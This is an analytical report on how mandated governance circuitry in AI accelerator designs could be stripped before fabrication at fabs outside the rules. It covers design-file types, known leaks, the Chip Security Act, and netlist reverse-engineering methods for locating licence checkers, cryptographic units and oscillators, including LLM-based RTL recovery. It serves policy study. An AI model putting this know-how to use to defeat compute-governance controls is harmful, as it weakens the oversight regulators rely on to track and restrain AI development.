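# Removing mandated governance circuitry from AI chip designs before they are made at a fab outside the rules

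## Governance circuits, chip designs and fabs outside the rules

Large AI models are trained and run on AI accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic these models require. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPU are the best known. Few companies design competitive accelerators, and even fewer factories (fabs) can make them, so governments and researchers have proposed rules enforced through the chips themselves. Under the more ambitious proposals, every accelerator would carry a governance block, which is circuitry that lets a regulator, a manufacturer or a treaty body verify, meter, license or stop the chip's use. Stripping means removing or permanently disabling that block in the design files before anyone makes a chip from them.

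In a hypothetical case, a company designs an accelerator with a mandated block that checks for a licence. The block needs a new permit signed by a regulator every ninety days, and without one the arithmetic units stop. Someone copies the design files and passes them to a buyer in a country outside the agreement behind the mandate. The buyer's engineers find the block, remove it, repair the connections left open and test the altered design in simulation. Then they send it to a local non-participating fab, meaning one that does not enforce the requirement. If all goes well, the finished chips do the same arithmetic as the originals and need no permit.

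Several things could go wrong. The stolen files may be incomplete. The company may have built the block into circuits the chip needs to work. The local fab may be unable to make transistors as small as the design assumes. A single overlooked fault can add months of work and require a new set of masks, the stencils a fab uses to print each layer of the chip.

### What a governance block would do

In the location check, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that takes *t* seconds puts the chip within *ct*/2 of the server, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply that takes ten milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km. Signals in optical fibre move at about two-thirds of the speed of light and network equipment adds delay,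 so the true distance is usually much shorter than this limit. The limit holds as long as the key stays in the chip.

Usage metering counts the arithmetic that a chip performs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, memory accesses, traffic on its links and power draw. A governance meter would add logic that compares the count with a limit set in a licence. A time-limited licence works like the ninety-day permit above. The chip stores the regulator's public key, checks the signature and expiry date on each licence, and stops or slows down when the last valid one runs out. In attestation, the chip signs a statement about itself, such as which firmware it is running, and an outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's list of genuine keys.

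The effect of stripping depends on which circuitry is removed. A chip without its licence check or metering cap still runs. A chip without the circuitry behind attestation or a location check can no longer produce a valid signature, so anyone who requests one learns that something is wrong. This is useful in a declared data centre with inspectors, or where a cloud customer insists on proof, but it doesn't help in an undeclared building where no one requests a signature.

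Most of this circuitry does not yet exist in a form that a regulator could rely on. Ansari rates twenty proposed mechanisms on a four-point scale from deployable today to speculative, and classes on-chip metering as still needing research, meaning that it is plausible but has no working prototype. The paper takes its timeline from an earlier estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues, who allowed 18 months to four years for leading chip firms to develop such mechanisms and four more years for the new chips to spread. Had the firms started in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, governed chips would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari adds that the approach depends on chip manufacturing staying concentrated in a few places, and that this concentration will last about as long. So the circuitry might become common just as more fabs outside the rules become able to make good accelerators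 without it.

### Three ways to build it

The cheapest way to add governance functions to a chip is through firmware. Recent data-centre accelerators already contain a small security processor that checks signatures on the chip's software at start-up. A vendor could add location or licence checks to this processor, or repurpose the chip's existing performance counters. Ansari judges adapted counters the weakest option against a determined adversary, because engineers built them for debugging and firmware can access them. Firmware is weaker still against stripping. There may be no governance circuit to remove, and whoever has a chip made decides which signing keys it will accept, and so which firmware it will run.

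A second approach, central to the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) proposal, puts enforcement in a separate guarantee processor. This processor shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the accelerator and monitors every instruction and all data going in or out. Ansari finds this easier to harden physically than the alternatives, though it creates a single point of failure and nobody has published its effect on performance. Physical hardening does not stop someone who has the accelerator's design from building the accelerator without the enclosure. Leaving out the guarantee processor may take little engineering work unless the accelerator was designed to depend on it.

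The remaining option spreads the governance circuitry through the accelerator as thousands of small blocks, each gating logic that the chip needs for ordinary work. Ansari considers redundancy its strength and physical exposure its weakness, since the blocks lie all over the chip's surface with no common shell around them. Exposure to probes doesn't matter to an engineer who works from the design files and never handles the original chip. For that engineer, removal is laborious because each block is tied to the working logic.

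The ranking of these options therefore depends on the attack. Ansari recommends adapted counters for domestic regulation in the near term, where cloud providers cooperate, and enclosed guarantee processors where the stakes are higher. This advice is sensible for finished chips held by people who might tamper with them, but it applies poorly to a buyer with the design files and a fab, because an enclosure gives no protection against such a buyer.

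### From source code to chip

A digital chip begins as register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which looks like a program but describes hardware, specifying which values the chip stores and what happens to them at each tick of the clock. The company designing the accelerator holds this code, and much of its engineering staff works with some part of it. The company seldom owns all of the code, because accelerators include blocks licensed from other firms, such as small processor cores and memory controllers. The licensors may supply these blocks as readable source, as encrypted source, or only in a later and less readable form. The company also has a body of tests and proofs that is nearly as valuable as the code, because the company uses it for functional verification, which establishes before manufacture that the design does what it should.

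Synthesis software then turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The gates come from a library of standard cells for one manufacturing process, so the design is already partly tied to one fab. The design company holds the netlist, and often a contractor does too, because many firms that commission their own accelerators hire another company for the physical design.

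Physical design produces the layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip, usually in a format called GDSII. To draw a layout that a fab can make, engineers need the fab's process design kit, which contains its design rules, device models and cell data. The fab releases this kit only under confidentiality agreements. Engineers also need hard IP, which consists of circuits already drawn for one process, typically memories and high-speed links. The supplier of a hard IP circuit may give the designers only an outline with the connection points marked and leave the fab to insert the full drawing at the end, in which case the design company never has a complete drawing of its own chip.

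The chip's designer sends the finished layout to the fab, a step called tape-out. The fab, or a mask shop working for it, adjusts the shapes to allow for the optics of printing and writes them onto masks. An advanced chip needs dozens of masks, which the fab keeps. The wafers spend months in production. Other companies then test the chips, cut them apart and package them with stacks of high-bandwidth memory from still other suppliers.

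Every chip has to pass through a fab, but the fab normally receives the layout, a drawing of the chip's physical shapes, rather than the source code (RTL). A participating fab that wanted to enforce a governance mandate would have to recognise the required block in a drawing with billions of transistors, or rely on someone else's certificate that the block is there. Someone removing the block could edit the RTL, which is the easiest form to read and change, but would then have to redo every later design step. Editing the layout avoids that repetition, but the layout is hard to understand and works only for the fab it was drawn for.

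### Stripping, tampering and starting afresh

Tampering starts with a finished chip, so it requires no fab or design files. An attacker might exploit a flaw in the chip's firmware, or open the package and interfere with the circuits. Unless the attacker finds a software flaw common to every unit, they must repeat the work on each chip. Tamper sensors, sealed enclosures and inspections are meant to slow that work or make it easier to detect.

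Stripping governance circuitry from a design takes nearly all its effort before the first chip exists, whereas tampering takes effort for each chip. Once the altered design works, every chip made from it is ungoverned without further work. Unlike a tamperer, the attacker needs a usable copy of the design and a fab willing and able to make it. Any defence has to lie in the design itself or in control over design files and fabs. An altered design counts as stripped whether the engineers delete the governance block or leave it in place and wire its output permanently to "licence valid", and whether they stole the design or hold it under a lawful licence.

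Designing a new accelerator without a governance block requires no leak, and China's Huawei already designs its own accelerators, the Ascend line. But it does require a full design team, years of work and software that people will want to use. A capable state will strip a stolen design only if that takes less effort than designing a new chip. Stripping also has to compete with smuggling finished chips, which probably takes less effort than a new design.

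### What the proponents concede

People who propose governance blocks know about this gap. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, the last of three reports on flexHEGs commissioned by the British research funder ARIA, divide attacks on such a system into two groups. One is tampering with governed devices by corrupting their manufacture, diverting them to a secret data centre or altering them in place. The other is amassing computing power that was never governed. Their list of ways to do this begins with secretly manufacturing powerful chips without the mechanism, followed by stockpiling ungoverned chips that are legal to own.

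According to Aarne and Petrie, the second family matters when the aim is a norm that binds everyone, and they expect most real policy goals to need some assurance of that kind. Ungoverned chips elsewhere are irrelevant if the aim is only to make sure that a particular company does nothing dangerous with a particular set of chips. Compromising one device may be enough to carry a powerful model out of the governed system, whereas breaking rules on the development of models takes a large number of chips. Stripping the circuitry from a design has a high fixed cost but can be repeated across chips for free, so it suits only the second of these purposes. Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of unregistered computing will probably always exist, but they doubt that this would stop the system from governing the most powerful models.

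The proposed defences are thorough where production is under oversight. Manufacturing equipment for guarantee processors might be locked to the approved design, so that making any other would require an international representative's authorisation. Inspectors would closely examine and image a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If *p* is the share of devices sampled and *n* the number of compromised ones, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At that sampling rate, the chance is 63% for a thousand compromised devices and over 99% for five thousand. But a fab outside the agreement doesn't admit inspectors, so *p* is zero there and sampling would catch nothing, however many chips the fab makes.

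For that case, Aarne and Petrie rely on other means: a registry of fabs, relevant chips and data centres; supply-chain tracking; and national intelligence agencies, which would look for violations much as they look for secret nuclear weapons work. They emphasise detection because they assume states can deter what they can detect by threatening retaliation. None of these measures physically prevents a state with its own fabs and designers from making accelerators without the block. They restrain it through the risk of discovery and retaliation.

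Standardising governance circuitry could also make it easier to remove. Security features in today's commercial chips are often tightly integrated with the maker's other proprietary systems, which makes it hard for a government to require other manufacturers to copy the security features alone. Aarne and Petrie therefore lean towards components that an international body could review and standardise, and they cite open-source projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra as models. This helps with trust, since suspicious states can look for backdoors. But it also favours a self-contained module with published internals and well-defined connections, which an engineer with the design files would find easiest to identify and remove. A treaty would have to balance standardisation against resistance to removal.

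### The Chip Security Act

As of early December 2026, no American statute requires a governance block in an accelerator. The closest measure is the Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill. Its definition of a "chip security mechanism" has covered software, firmware, hardware and physical measures since the first version, U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to the think tank American Compass. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes that version and notes that on-site inspections are one of about four options, any of which would suffice if the Commerce Department chose it. An exporter could therefore comply without changing the silicon. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that running the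 scheme would require $12 million in discretionary spending through 2031.

A later draft, Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June for the House's annual defence bill, goes further in the same direction. It lists audits at the customer's site, attestations by reliable operators, and pings to a trusted landmark server through secure software or firmware, and lets Commerce approve other methods. It does not direct Commerce to require mechanisms that might hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch, or location checks that call for physical changes to hardware. Nor does it direct Commerce to apply the requirements to companies that fabricate chips without designing them. These clauses do not forbid Commerce from doing so, since another clause preserves its existing export-control powers. Still, under that wording, chip designs would not have to include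 governance circuitry, and even TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced accelerators, would have no duty to check for it.

The public argument over feasibility concerns this lighter kind of measure. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. Foster had nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment. If his account is right, Nvidia can report where its chips are, but it is still unclear whether anyone can build a licence check that withstands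 an attacker with the source code.

The bill's likely route into law is the annual National Defense Authorization Act. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that by July the bill's supporters were moving to attach three export-control measures to that package. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). A day later, Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval needed, that House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and that the text of the package was still to come. The act was therefore close to passage, but the final wording could differ from the March and June versions.

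The MATCH Act, another bill in the package, is more directly relevant to stripping because it would affect which fabs outside the rules can make advanced chips at all. It would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Faisal reports that an earlier draft barred suppliers from maintaining restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened this to require American permission.

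The Chip Security Act could still lead to hardware requirements later. The June text gives the Commerce Department one year from enactment to impose the first mechanisms and two years from enactment to assess stronger ones, including methods that prevent tampering or disabling. The department may make the stronger mechanisms compulsory up to two years after the assessment, which could be as late as the end of 2030 if the Act is enacted in December 2026. The assessment must estimate the cost of tampering with, disabling or otherwise circumventing each method at scale. If that clause survives, the department will have to give Congress the estimate by the end of 2028.

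## How designs reach outsiders and what the files contain

How hard it is to strip out a governance block depends first on what the attacker starts with. An attacker who has an accelerator's readable source code, tests and documentation can begin editing straight away, but one who has only finished chips has nothing to edit. Each step from source code to silicon loses some of the information the designers had, and an attacker who starts from a later step must recover it, recreate it or manage without it.

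### What each kind of file leaves out

Suppose a governance block stops the arithmetic units when a licence expires. In the RTL, this could be one line, in a file named after the licence checker, that switches the units off when a signal called "licence valid" is false. Synthesis turns that line into a few gates among many millions. *HWRE-BENCH* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well AI agents can understand circuits they did not design, notes that synthesis discards names and hierarchy (the division of the design into nested modules). Synthesis also discards word-level structure, such as the fact that 32 separate wires together carry one number, and the parameters that let the code generate larger or smaller versions of the same circuit.

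How much information a file lacks also depends on whose copy it is. The benchmark's circuits come at four levels of difficulty, from a layout with its cell and port names intact to one in which the reader must work out each cell's function from the shapes of its transistors. A netlist copied from a design company's own server would probably be near the easy end, because engineers like to keep register and module names so that they can trace timing faults back to the source code.

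| What the outsider holds | What is missing | What the holder can change | What the holder must rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RTL with tests and documents | Other suppliers' hard IP; cell data for a different fab | Any digital part of the design, with a way to check the result | The physical design, including memories and high-speed links for the new fab |
| RTL without tests | Test suites and reference models, as well as hard IP and cell data | Any digital part, with weak evidence that the result works | A test suite and the physical design |
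| Netlist | Source code, tests, most of the hierarchy and word-level structure, many names | Gates and connections whose purpose the holder has worked out | An understanding of the relevant circuits, a test suite, and a version in the new fab's cells |
| Layout | Everything missing from a netlist, and the list of connections | Small areas of the drawing, if the fab uses the same process | The netlist; for a different process, the whole physical design |
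| Finished chips only | Every design file | Individual chips, by tampering | The layout, from images of the chip's layers, and then the netlist |

The difference between having a netlist and having a layout is smaller than the table suggests. Zhou and colleagues describe recovering a netlist from a layout as mechanical, and their agents wrote their own software to do it. But their circuits had about two thousand cells and were drawn with openly published process design kits. A thief with a layout for one of TSMC's leading processes would also need the matching cell library, or have to identify every type of cell from its transistors.

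Missing tests are a subtler problem. Anyone with the RTL or a correct netlist already has an exact simulation model of the original chip, so they can compare its behavior with that of the altered design. But they don't know which situations to test. Zhou and colleagues gave agents the specification of a small switching circuit and a version with eight planted faults, and asked for tests that would accept a correct design and reject faulty ones. Of 29 failed attempts, 26 missed at least one of ten further faults that the graders had held back, and only four rejected the correct design. An accelerator is far larger than this circuit, and its maker's test suite contains awkward cases that engineers found over years of work.

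Someone who has only finished chips has to start in a laboratory. Farahmandi's *Secure Heterogenous Integration* describes the usual method, which is to remove the chip's layers one at a time, photograph each, recover a netlist from the images and then work out what the circuits do. A finished chip is also useful to someone who has the design files, because it shows how the original behaves at full speed with real software.

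### What is known to have leaked

The best-documented theft of accelerator secrets is the case of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. Ding pasted their contents into the notes application on a company laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded those, which helped Ding avoid immediate detection. Google logged certain transfers out of its network, but it found these uploads only after learning, at the end of December 2023, that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a start-up.

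The indictment lists seven categories of trade secret. One consists of instruction sets, protocols, internal specifications and "implementation level details" for the four main components of the TPU. The rest cover the design and operation of TPU and GPU systems, the software that runs them, and a component and software for Google's network cards. The indictment does not name RTL, netlists, layouts or test suites. The "implementation level details" could include passages of code, but PDFs made from pasted notes are not files that synthesis software can process. Ding also worked on data-centre software, which may explain why so much of the material concerns systems rather than the inside of the chip. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) refers to stolen "chip blueprints", though the charges seem to describe specifications more than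 manufacturing files.

Prosecutors treated 105 documents as trade secrets and said the documents had let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The defence replied that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell them, and that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them. A jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts in January 2026. In August, the judge threw out the seven espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, but let the seven theft counts stand, Reuters reported. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

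Ding told investors that copying and modifying Google's technology would be enough to build an AI supercomputer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Specifications could well help a team designing its own accelerator, but they would not give it a TPU design to alter. The public evidence does not show that a complete, manufacturable TPU design left Google.

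The theft from Nvidia in February 2022 may have come closer. A group called Lapsus$ said it had taken a terabyte of data and published almost 20 gigabytes, IndustryWeek reported. Nvidia confirmed that the intruders had taken employee credentials and proprietary information, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms Hackers Stole Intellectual Property As DLSS Source Code Leaks Online*. The source code in that headline is for Nvidia's image-upscaling software. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked* reported that the leak also included files Nvidia uses to test and simulate its chip designs. The group also threatened to release a 250-gigabyte hardware folder that it said contained Verilog, a language engineers use to write RTL.

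The Lapsus$ case doesn't establish that a complete GPU design leaked either, because the claim came from extortionists with a strong motive to exaggerate, and Nvidia's public confirmation did not cover RTL. If the folder was genuine and complete, Lapsus$ had something near the top row of the table, though the files would be nearly five years old by now.

Lapsus$ wanted Nvidia to remove a limit that made its GeForce RTX 30 graphics cards worse at mining cryptocurrency. This commercial limit was fairly similar to a governance block, since it restricted one use of hardware that people owned. The group said it had Nvidia's chip source code, but it still needed Nvidia to lift the limit, because source code doesn't change existing cards and the group presumably had no fab to make new ones.

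The TSMC case concerned process secrets, which are separate from chip designs. In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer who had moved to the Taiwanese arm of the equipment maker Tokyo Electron, to ten years in prison. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026) says that Chen repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential information on the 2-nanometre process, including details of etching equipment, to help Tokyo Electron win more of TSMC's business. Investigators also found TSMC material on processes below 14 nanometres in Tokyo Electron's cloud storage. Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that the 2-nanometre technology had leaked to third parties.

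The reported material did not include customers' chip designs, although TSMC receives the layouts of the accelerators it makes. Etching data could help a non-participating fab improve its process if the fab obtained it, but it would not give an attacker a chip design from which to remove the governance circuitry.

Two kinds of case from 2025 and 2026 are relevant, though neither involves a known theft of an accelerator design. In February 2026, a federal grand jury in California indicted three engineers for allegedly stealing documents about mobile processor security and cryptography from Google and other companies. The US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* alleges that two of them photographed hundreds of computer screens over several months, and that some of the photographs were opened on a personal device in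 Iran. The chips were not AI accelerators, but a governance block would rely on similar keys and signature checks.

Hackers have also targeted contract manufacturers. Foxconn confirmed a cyberattack in May 2026 after a gang said it had stolen 11 million files connected with major customers' projects (Ticong, 2026, *Hackers Claim 11M Files Stolen From Foxconn, Supplier to Apple and Nvidia*). iDrop News' *Foxconn Confirms Cyberattack* reports that a sample contained board layouts, documentation on integrated circuits and network diagrams for AMD, Intel and Google projects. SC Media's *Tech giants' data possibly exposed in RansomHub-claimed Luxshare hack* reports that another gang claimed to have taken mechanical drawings and electrical layout data belonging to Nvidia and other customers from Luxshare, a Chinese electronics manufacturer. Companies that assemble boards and servers need to know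 where a chip's pins are and how much heat it gives off, but they don't need its RTL. A board layout shows the wiring around the chip but nothing inside it.

There is no public evidence in these cases that a complete, ready-to-manufacture accelerator design left the company that owned it. This is only weak reassurance, because a state intelligence service that had copied one would not announce it, and the company might never notice or might prefer to keep quiet. The known cases are also biased towards what one person can carry. Pasting text into notes or photographing a screen works for a few thousand pages, but poorly for hundreds of gigabytes of interdependent files.

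Partial leaks could also be combined. Specifications like those Ding took would help someone with an anonymous netlist identify its circuits and what they do, if both came from the same generation of chip.

### What a licensee receives

A licence can lawfully give an outsider more than any confirmed theft has. Chip companies routinely license designs, though usually for a component such as a processor core and seldom for a whole accelerator. Under the most generous terms, the licensee gets readable RTL, documentation, a test suite and something no thief gets, which is help from the licensor's engineers, who can explain why a circuit is there and what depends on it. Companies sometimes license whole processor designs this way, as AMD did when it licensed its server-processor technology to joint ventures with the Chinese company Hygon.

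Other licensors supply encrypted RTL that only approved design software can open, so the licensee can simulate and synthesise the block without reading the code. This protection weakens later in the design flow because a fab can't print an encrypted mask, so the finished layout has to contain the real gates. A licensee that does its own physical design and holds the full layout is therefore at least as well placed as someone who has stolen one, and usually better, because it also has documentation for the block's connections.

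Hard IP restricts the licensee more, especially if only the fab receives the complete drawing, because the licensee may then never see how the circuit works inside.

A regulator could have the governance block delivered in encrypted or hard form, with the rest of the accelerator in readable source. This would hide how the block checks a licence but do much less to prevent its removal. The surrounding RTL would still show where the block connects and which circuits depend on its output, and someone removing the block needs to understand those connections more than its internal workings.

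### Contract terms and export rules

A licence agreement could require the licensee to keep the governance block in every chip based on the design, and forbid changes to the block or anything that depends on it. It could also name the fabs that may make the chips, let the licensor inspect each layout before tape-out, and require the licensee to return or destroy the files when the agreement ends. If the licensee broke these terms, the licensor could withdraw its engineers, end the licence, sue for damages, and ask a court to stop production.

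Export rules could add a government penalty to the private one. American export controls cover technology as well as goods, so sending controlled design files abroad, or passing them from one foreign country to another, can require a government licence. The government can attach conditions to a licence, which could include keeping the governance block intact. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over some chips made abroad with American technology or equipment. But a rule against removing a governance block would still have to come from a new mandate or a specific licence condition.

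All of these measures are strongest before the files leave, when a government can still refuse the export licence and a company can decide not to sell. Afterwards, the licensor has to discover a breach that could take place entirely on the licensee's own computers. Proving it may require taking apart a chip that the licensee never sells abroad. The licensor then needs a court with power over the licensee. If the licensee's own government wants the ungoverned chips, a local court is unlikely to stop production, and a foreign judgment may apply only to the licensee's assets and sales in other countries.

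Promises to destroy files are even weaker. According to the US Department of Justice, Ding gave Google a signed statement, dated 8 December 2023, that all copies of its non-public information were gone. Five weeks later, the FBI searched Ding's cloud account and found more than 1,000 files of confidential information.

The penalties in the same case show roughly how far the law reaches. Ding, who was in the United States, was sentenced to a year less one day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). On 19 October 2026 the United States sanctioned five entities in China, including Ding's start-up and an investment firm that ran a programme for new companies. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or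 bonds (China Money Network, 2026, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*). The sanctions could hurt a start-up that hopes for American money, but they would matter less to a state-funded chip programme and cannot bring back a copied file.

A licensee that still depends on the licensor has more to lose by breaking a promise. It may need corrections to the design, software updates, help with the next generation or continued access to foreign design software. These needs give it good reason to keep its promise as long as the relationship is worth more to it than the ungoverned chips, but much less reason if it expects foreign governments to cut it off anyway.

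### Which access matters most

Full RTL with its tests is the most valuable set of design files for an outsider to have. The names and hierarchy make the governance block easier to find, the outsider can edit the same source the engineers wrote, and the tests show whether an edit has broken something else. RTL is also much less tied to one fab than a netlist or a layout, which matters a lot because the fab that made the original chip is probably covered by the rules and the buyer has to use another one.

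A stolen layout could be the better starting point only if the non-participating fab can closely reproduce the original process, since the buyer could then keep most of the physical design and change only a small part of it. Such a close match is unlikely for the most advanced accelerators. Finished chips are by far the easiest of the five to obtain, since companies sell them in large numbers and smugglers move them across borders, but they require the most reconstruction before the governance circuitry can be removed from the design.

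A lawful licensee with full RTL is better placed to remove the governance block than a thief with the same files. The licensee can ask questions, check that nothing is missing and train its staff on the design for years before its government leaves the agreement or stops enforcing it. A licensor would therefore protect the block better by withholding readable source and tests than by adding a clause that forbids its removal.

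## Finding the governance circuits in a design

Removing a governance block requires knowing which circuits belong to it and which others depend on it. With documented RTL, an engineer might find the block in an afternoon. It has a name, the design documents explain what it does, and the tests probably include one for an expired licence. Ordinary design software will list every signal that enters or leaves it. With only a netlist or a layout, the same engineer has to find the few gates that check a licence among millions of unlabelled ones.

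Reading a bare netlist used to be slow work done by a small number of specialists. Three papers from November 2026 report that language models did much of this work for a few dollars, though on circuits far smaller than an accelerator.

### Searching source code and specifications

Chip companies already search their own designs for security-critical parts so that their security teams know which to test most thoroughly. Experts have traditionally done this by hand. *LAsset* (2026) describes software that uses a language model to identify these parts from a chip's RTL and specification. It found up to 90% of them in whole systems-on-chip and 93% in single blocks. A licence checker and its stored keys are the kind of parts such software looks for.

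Testers can tolerate a first list that misses one part in ten, but the gaps are more serious for someone stripping a design, since one overlooked check may stop the finished chip from working. But an engineer with the documents can fill most of the gaps by checking the list against them.

*SV-LLM* (2025) identifies security-critical parts from the specification alone, for cases where the RTL is missing or incomplete. Specifications like those Linwei Ding copied could therefore help a thief who doesn't yet have a design file to search.

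A mandate could also make the governance circuits easier to find. Aarne and Petrie favour an openly reviewed, standardised block, which would also serve as a reference copy. Comparing unknown gates with a library of known circuits is one of the most common ways to identify them, so the copy would help even if the netlist contains no names.

### Recovering structure from gates

Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, by which they mean recovering a netlist and working out what it does. Much of the work on netlists starts by grouping gates. For example, a register that holds a 32-bit number consists of 32 one-bit storage cells called flip-flops. Even after synthesis, these usually share control signals, take their inputs from similar-looking logic and connect to the same neighbouring registers. They also often lie close together in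 a layout. Software can use these clues to reduce the gates to a much smaller set of registers and map which registers feed which.

Arithmetic circuits can also be recognized by how their output bits depend on their input bits. An adder passes carries from each bit to the next, so the lowest bits of an input can affect many bits of the result and the highest bits only a few. This helps an analyst put unlabeled wires in order. Once the software has a guess, for example that a group of gates adds two 16-bit numbers, a solver can prove the guess or find an input for which it is wrong. The proof depends only on what the gates compute, so it works however the synthesis software arranged them.

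The logic that doesn't fit these patterns is largely control logic. Each of its flip-flops tends to have different logic around it. Many feed back into themselves, because a controller's next state depends on its current one, and they control other circuits through enable and reset signals. A licence checker would be mostly control logic attached to a cryptographic unit. It has to connect to the arithmetic units to stop them, and that connection is in the netlist even when all the names have been removed.

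The connection is hard to follow because arithmetic units pause for many ordinary reasons, such as waiting for data or saving power, and the signals for these reasons may merge before they reach the units. Karadağ and colleagues add that some methods rely on a controller forming a small, separate loop of flip-flops, whereas feedback in real designs often joins control and data logic into one large interconnected group.

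### Does cryptography stand out?

Encryption circuits do stand out in a netlist. Many ciphers scramble data with small tables called S-boxes, and *A Look at the Dark Side of Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019) reports that these tables have a characteristic form that makes the cipher detectable. *HAL* (Speith, Langheinrich and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source program for netlist analysis. One of its plugins scans for ciphers automatically, then tries to identify each one from its S-boxes.

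This evidence concerns symmetric ciphers, in which both sides share a key. Checking a permit signed by a regulator instead requires public-key arithmetic on numbers hundreds or thousands of bits long. AI accelerators mostly multiply numbers of 4 to 32 bits, so a 256-bit multiplier should stand out. This is only an inference, because none of the plugins Speith and colleagues describe looks for public-key units. A designer could also split the long multiplication into many short ones on an ordinary-looking multiplier, or run it as software on the chip's security processor.

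Random-number generators can be easy or hard to find, depending on their design. A chip that creates its own keys needs one, and *Correlation Bounds and Markov Analysis for Ring-Oscillator TRNGs* (2026) notes that free-running oscillators are a popular basis for them. In a ring oscillator, several inverters form a loop, so the signal keeps switching, and noise makes its timing slightly unpredictable. Software can easily spot this loop because ordinary digital logic avoids loops that contain no storage element. Amazon's cloud service rents out FPGAs, which are chips that customers can rewire, and its netlist checker rejects designs with such loops because attackers can misuse oscillators, according to *Security of Cloud FPGAs* (2020). Researchers got past checks of this kind by putting a latch or flip-flop in the loop, so software might miss a generator that was deliberately disguised.

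Finding a cryptographic unit does not by itself identify the governance block. An accelerator also checks signatures on its firmware at start-up and may encrypt the data on its links. Similarly, a ring oscillator could be a temperature sensor, since its frequency varies with heat. If the governance block uses the existing security processor's cryptography, there is no separate cryptographic unit to find. Cryptography is a good place to start, but the analyst must then work out how each connected circuit uses the result.

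### Two decades of human-led work

Earlier researchers automated parts of this work and did the rest by hand. More than a decade ago, algorithms could identify the function of 68% of the gates in a system-on-chip with over 375,000 logic elements. But after some gates are labelled as an adder, an analyst still has to work out what the adder is for. HAL, which became public in 2019, gave analysts a shared program for exploring netlists, and Speith and colleagues count 23 papers that use it. In one of these projects, researchers reverse-engineered the FPGA in the iPhone 7. According to Karadağ and colleagues, they traced simulation results by hand and used partly automated simulation to reproduce the circuit's behaviour in Python.

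Karadağ and colleagues, whose search for papers ended in December 2025, found that nobody had automated the process from start to finish. The tools did not fit together, many relied on hand-tuned thresholds, and almost all assumed a netlist without errors, which is unrealistic for anyone who recovers the netlist by photographing a chip layer by layer. Academic work of that kind also lags far behind the industry. Of 40 papers that gave the chip's manufacturing generation, only four dealt with the FinFET transistors that came into use around 2012, and none dealt with the newest type.

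None of this does much to protect a company whose netlist has leaked, because a netlist copied from a server contains no photographic errors and its holder can skip the imaging. The assumption that Karadağ and colleagues criticise is correct in this case.

### What language models recovered in 2026

Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026), in *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, gave commercial language models netlists without names and asked for readable RTL. Their system, LOCA, divides a netlist into pieces, each containing all the logic that sets the next value of a group of related registers. Separate agents rewrite the pieces, and a checking program either proves each rewrite equivalent to the original gates or returns an example where the two differ. A run counted as a success only if the checker proved the complete RTL equivalent and the RTL had over 60% fewer Boolean operators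 than the netlist. The second condition prevented a model from passing by copying out the gates.

Efe and colleagues tested 21 combinations of a model and a circuit. LOCA succeeded at least once on 17 of them, while giving the model the whole netlist in one prompt succeeded on six. The gap was larger across individual runs, where LOCA succeeded in 88 of 119 and the single prompt in seven of 152. With Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 model, the median cost per run was between 4 and 71 cents, depending on the circuit.

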